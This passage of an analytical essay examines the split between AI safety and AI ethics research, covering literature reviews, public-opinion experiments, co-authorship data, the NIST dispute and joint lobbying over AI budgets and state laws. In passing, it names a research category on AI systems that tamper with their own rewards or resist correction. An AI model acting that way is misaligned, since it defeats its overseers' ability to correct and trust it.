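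On 1 November 2023, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research to find out what safety researchers work on. They looked for papers that combined AI terms with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". The search returned 2,666 papers, and they found another 117 by following citations from 11 influential works. They read these, kept 383 and sorted them by the type of risk addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as image classifiers that fail on blurred or mislabelled data.

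The review supports Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's claim that safety research has never been only about extinction. It is weaker evidence that fairness belongs in the same field, because none of the search terms referred to fairness or bias. The search term "robust" also skewed the results towards research on noisy data, and the search missed most of the preprints and forum posts in which frontier-risk researchers publish. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh collected no funding data, so their suggestion that a wider framing attracts money is a prediction.

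### The case for a separate category

People who want a separate category for frontier risk can also cite the same review. The smallest of its eight groups, "undesirable behaviour", covered systems that tamper with their own rewards or resist correction, and included the few papers directly about existential risk. The field, broadly defined, had produced much research on noisy data but little on the failures that frontier-risk researchers fear most.

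*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) made an early case for treating existential risks from AI as a separate research subject. It argued that an AI system could threaten humanity's existence without matching human intelligence, and that the subject deserved some immediate attention even though researchers disagreed widely about when human-level AI might arrive.

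The two groups also test systems differently. Frontier-risk researchers often attack a model to find its worst failures, while ethics researchers audit how a system affects different groups of people. Some frontier-risk problems need unusual experiments. To study how people might supervise a model that knows more than they do, researchers can choose a task on which the model is better than the supervisor but worse than an expert. The supervisor tries to get good answers from the model, and the expert checks them. A panel of fairness specialists might struggle to judge such a proposal, and a panel of machine learning theorists might misjudge an audit of hiring software.

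The most serious problem for Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument is that the money may go to easier topics. It depends on funders with a broad remit choosing projects on merit, but they also point out that technical work on existing systems is much easier to carry out and assess. A cautious panel could therefore keep funding such work without deciding that frontier risk matters less. Most of the first awards in NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, for example, went to research on robots, vehicles, power grids and general theory, although Open Philanthropy had contributed because of potential risks from advanced AI.

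A funder could guard against this by reserving part of a broad programme for frontier risk. That would keep both groups' concerns in one programme, but officials would still need a narrow definition to decide which projects qualified for the reserved money.

A separate name may not keep its narrow meaning either. *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, an essay by a longtime researcher on existential risk, says that by 2021 "AI alignment" had overtaken "AI safety" as the more specific term for technical work on that risk. A colleague recently described their own work to the writer as "alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". The writer now uses the term "AI x-safety".

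### Critics who distrust the safety label

Some researchers and campaigners who work on present harms would not want to be counted as part of AI safety, however broadly it was defined. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) collects the complaints each side makes about the other. Critics on the ethics side say that researchers focused on extinction have taken over the public conversation, diverted money from work on harms already happening and helped recruit staff for the companies causing them. Some of the researchers focused on extinction deny that the ethics side is short of resources, and complain that it dismisses catastrophic risks with insults instead of arguments. Bristow and colleagues warn that these are stereotypes and that many people fit neither.

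An essay in Tech Policy Press repeats the charge that people who warn of extinction are diverting attention from their own business stake in AI. AlgorithmWatch, a European group that campaigns on automated decisions, would rather discuss accountability. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) write on its behalf in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* that the group takes long-term risks seriously, but that talk of superintelligence weakens AI governance.

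The AI Now Institute objects to AI companies defining safety. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, focus on risk thresholds, the levels of risk that a society will accept. Governments set these thresholds for nuclear systems during the Cold War. Khlaaf and West want democratic deliberation about how much harm from AI is acceptable, and think that AI companies are weakening the older standards by substituting their own. In a summary from the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf says that this leaves life-or-death decisions to people "with little public accountability". In September 2026 she called it a conflict of interest for companies to report the risks of their own products, according to the institute's list of press coverage.

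Khlaaf and West want AI to meet the safety standards that engineers apply to other dangerous technologies. But adding bias to a list of safety topics would do little to satisfy them if AI companies still decided what counted as safe. They might even think it made matters worse, because it would give those companies a say over fairness as well.

### Whether concern about one risk reduces concern about the other

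Many present-harm advocates also believe that attention to extinction comes at their expense. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 members of the public. Hoes and Gilardi ran the first with 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third with 4,800 Americans in June.

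Participants in each experiment read five news headlines with short introductions, all about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results. After the reading, they asked participants to rate how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how much they would matter.

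People who read headlines about existential risks rated AI as more capable of causing them, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms. The last column gives the probability, adjusted for the number of tests, of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change after existential-risk headlines | Adjusted probability |
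|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happened | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happened | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven results points towards distraction. In the second study, participants who had read about existential risks thought immediate harms would matter less, but the result narrowly missed the usual 0.05 significance threshold, and the larger third study did not reproduce it. Participants in all groups of the third study also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

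This is good evidence against the idea that a few frightening headlines make people stop caring about bias or misinformation. It is much weaker evidence about budgets, because a person can become more worried about two problems at once, but a committee with a fixed sum can only give more to one by giving less to the other. The participants also read the headlines only once, while an official might hear the same message for years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people perceive AI, likewise concludes that the experiments do not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

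A claim about institutions would also need evidence of causation. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes one such claim, that talk of extinction creates hype and investment that distract from current harms. It offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the investment made people worry more about extinction. It would be similarly difficult to show that frontier-risk advocates had taken money from fairness research in the United States, because the government there attacked that research for its own reasons.

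### How separate the researchers are

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* examines who writes papers with whom. Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model remove irrelevant results. Of the 6,442 papers left, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords and 609 matched both.

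Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaboration links joined people in the same category. But 51% of these authors had used keywords from both lists, so the groups may be less separate than the collaboration links suggest. However, a single keyword from the other list was enough to count an author as mixed.

Roytburg and Miller also found that the links between safety and ethics depend on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two sides. But the figure was still 52.9% when the researchers randomly reassigned the safety and ethics labels, so most of this dependence would exist in any network of the same shape. Only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5% under random labels, which is a clearer sign of a divide.

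They blame the divide partly on separate conferences, funding streams and university departments, and recommend events that require technical and social scientists to write papers together. They did not test whether such events would reduce the divide. If they did, a government could help by paying for joint projects. Co-authorship is an imperfect guide to political cooperation, because people who have never written a paper together can still lobby for the same budget.

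### The reported protest at NIST

In March 2024, VentureBeat reported that NIST employees were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano to the US AI Safety Institute. Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Many people in the movement see an AI catastrophe as a leading danger. The employees reportedly feared that Christiano's ties to it would compromise the institute's objectivity.

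VentureBeat relied on at least two anonymous sources and did not say whether they worked at NIST or how many employees had made the threat. The Department of Commerce still appointed Christiano.

Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists described a dispute that had as much to do with scientific methods as with which harms mattered. He called Christiano "extremely qualified" to work on chemical, biological and nuclear risks. He also sympathised with scientists at an agency known for careful measurement who now had to evaluate "hypothetical risks". VentureBeat mentioned critics who think effective altruists neglect bias and misinformation, but it did not attribute that complaint to the employees, so its report does not establish that present-harm researchers were rebelling against frontier-risk researchers.

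Members of the House Science Committee from both parties complained more directly about money in December 2023. They criticised NIST for planning research grants connected to the institute without announcing a competition, as VentureBeat also reported. They were particularly concerned about a partnership with RAND, a think tank with links to effective altruism. They wanted an open process, and fairness researchers had not lost the grants.

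The institute had a broad remit at the time, and its new consortium covered fairness as well as frontier AI. There was still suspicion about who would run it, but a month later civil rights groups and frontier-risk groups jointly asked Congress for money.

### The alliance against a ban on state AI laws

The two sides cooperated on a much larger scale in 2025, over regulation. On 22 May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have banned states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The Leadership Conference, a coalition of more than 240 civil rights organisations, wrote to senators urging them to remove the ban. More than 50 groups, including the NAACP and Color Of Change, signed the letter, according to Axios' *Civil rights groups urge Congress to oppose AI moratorium* (2025). The advocacy group Encode AI (2025) and several child-safety organisations led another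 letter, which had more than 140 signatories. On 30 June the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, joined the NAACP and dozens of children's and artists' groups in another appeal to the Senate.

Congress dropped the ban before President Trump signed the bill in July (Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws*, 2025). When supporters tried to put a similar ban into a defence bill, more than 250 organisations objected, including Mozilla and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA (Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress*).

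These groups did not have to agree on what AI safety means to oppose the ban. A civil rights group could oppose it to defend a law against biased hiring software, and a frontier-risk group could oppose it to defend a law on advanced models, without compromising with each other. The conservative Heritage Foundation also opposed the ban, partly to protect the powers of state legislatures, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*.

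Research budgets are different because members of a coalition may later compete for the money they win together. Senators did try to use broadband funding to persuade states to accept the ban, but this was not research money. The alliance is therefore good evidence that the two sides can work together against a shared threat, but weak evidence that they would agree on how to divide a grant programme.

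### Joint requests for research money

Letters to Congress about NIST's budget are more direct evidence. In April 2024 more than 80 organisations signed a letter asking for an additional $47.7 million for NIST's research, standards and testing on AI. A press release from the Federation of American Scientists (2024) lists the Center for AI Safety, a frontier-risk group, as one of five lead organisations. Other signatories included the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Leadership Conference's technology centre and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations working on extinction risk from AI. Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir also signed.

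The letter supported both the AI Safety Institute and NIST's risk management framework, which covers fairness, so every signatory had a reason to support it. Of these cases, the letter is the best evidence that a broad definition can unite the groups behind a funding request. But companies signed it too, which suggests that the request was also broad enough to attract anyone who wanted government standards.

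Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) led a similar letter the following May, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published another in April 2026.

| | April 2024 | May 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | More than 80 | 24 | 26 |
| Civil rights and civil liberties groups | ACLU, Leadership Conference's technology centre | National Fair Housing Alliance | None |
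| Examples of frontier-risk groups | Center for AI Safety, Future of Life Institute | Future of Life Institute, FAR.AI | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, FAR.AI |
| Request | $47.7 million more for AI work | The same $47.7 million | More than the existing $55 million for AI work |
| Main purpose given | Responsible development and use of AI | Preventing misuse and protecting national security | Innovation and competitiveness |

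Civil rights groups stopped appearing on the letters as the stated purpose moved away from their concerns, but the new wording may not be why they left. Most of the companies left too, as did the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The organisers were writing to a Republican Congress and had reason to choose arguments and partners that it would like. Groups such as the ACLU may also have been busy with other work in 2025.

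Some digital rights and consumer groups, such as Public Knowledge, signed all three letters, so the coalition still included organisations outside the frontier-risk movement. It was small compared with the coalition against the state-law ban, in large part because most child-safety organisations had no obvious stake in NIST's budget. Six groups, including the Future of Life Institute and Accountable Tech, signed both the May 2025 budget letter and the 30 June appeal to the Senate.

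#### What Congress provided

The 2024 request failed. Congress had cut NIST's overall budget by more than 10% for that fiscal year, and it kept the lower level for the next one. For fiscal year 2026, the House voted to raise the budget from $1.16 billion to $1.85 billion, with up to $55 million for AI research and measurement, according to MacKenzie's *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs*. MacKenzie's organisation had led the 2025 letter and mentioned the letter in that announcement.

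The letter may have helped, but NIST had other defenders. In March 2025 technology trade groups had told the commerce secretary that cuts would weaken the American AI industry (Axios' *Science and tech agency cuts spark industry pushback* (2025)), and reminded him that NIST's AI work had begun in Trump's first term (i2Coalition's *Advancing American AI Leadership* (2025)). After Congress approved the funding, seven computing societies thanked it for protecting science budgets at several agencies, including NSF and NASA (CASC's *Joint Society Thank you to Appropriators* (2026)). Lawmakers could have raised NIST's budget to protect American science in general, without any interest in AI safety.

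The increase also did little for the narrowest part of the budget. Congress allowed the AI Safety Institute up to $10 million in fiscal year 2024 and set aside $10 million for its successor, CAISI, in 2026. Neither the coalition nor dropping "safety" from the institute's name had raised that amount. CAISI's operating budget is reported as $15 million, so if that figure and the $10 million are both right, it must include other money.

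### Who defends a partner's money

Groups give up very little by signing a joint funding request. Suppose a coalition wins $48 million for AI research at one agency, and officials plan to spend $8 million of it on fairness. A year later, they move that $8 million to tests for biological misuse. The total is unchanged, and a frontier-risk group in the coalition benefits. If the group objects, it may annoy the officials who fund the research it wants. If the coalition still held together after the move, that would be much stronger evidence of unity than the signatures on its request.

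Some present-harm advocates have defended an institution that mattered to frontier-risk advocates. According to Fortune (2025), the Center for Democracy and Technology opposed the staff cuts reported at the AI Safety Institute in February 2025. So did Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, who called the institute "the only office protecting us against catastrophe". But the institute had not yet narrowed its remit, so the Center for Democracy and Technology may also have been defending the institute's work on present harms.

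There is less sign that frontier-risk groups support present-harm advocates in return. NIST deleted "AI fairness" from its consortium agreement in March 2025. The budget letter that followed in May, signed by several frontier-risk groups and the National Fair Housing Alliance, asked for more money for NIST's AI research, standards and testing but did not mention the deletion. The 2026 letter praised NIST's risk management framework and urged Congress to fund work that would support the AI Action Plan, although that plan had told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework.

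A budget letter's silence about those changes is limited evidence, because the signatories were trying to persuade the party responsible for them and could have protested elsewhere. They may also have thought that a bigger AI budget for NIST was the best way to protect every subject it studied. The Center for Democracy and Technology signed in 2024 and 2025 but not in 2026. It may have disliked the new wording, or it may not have been asked to sign.
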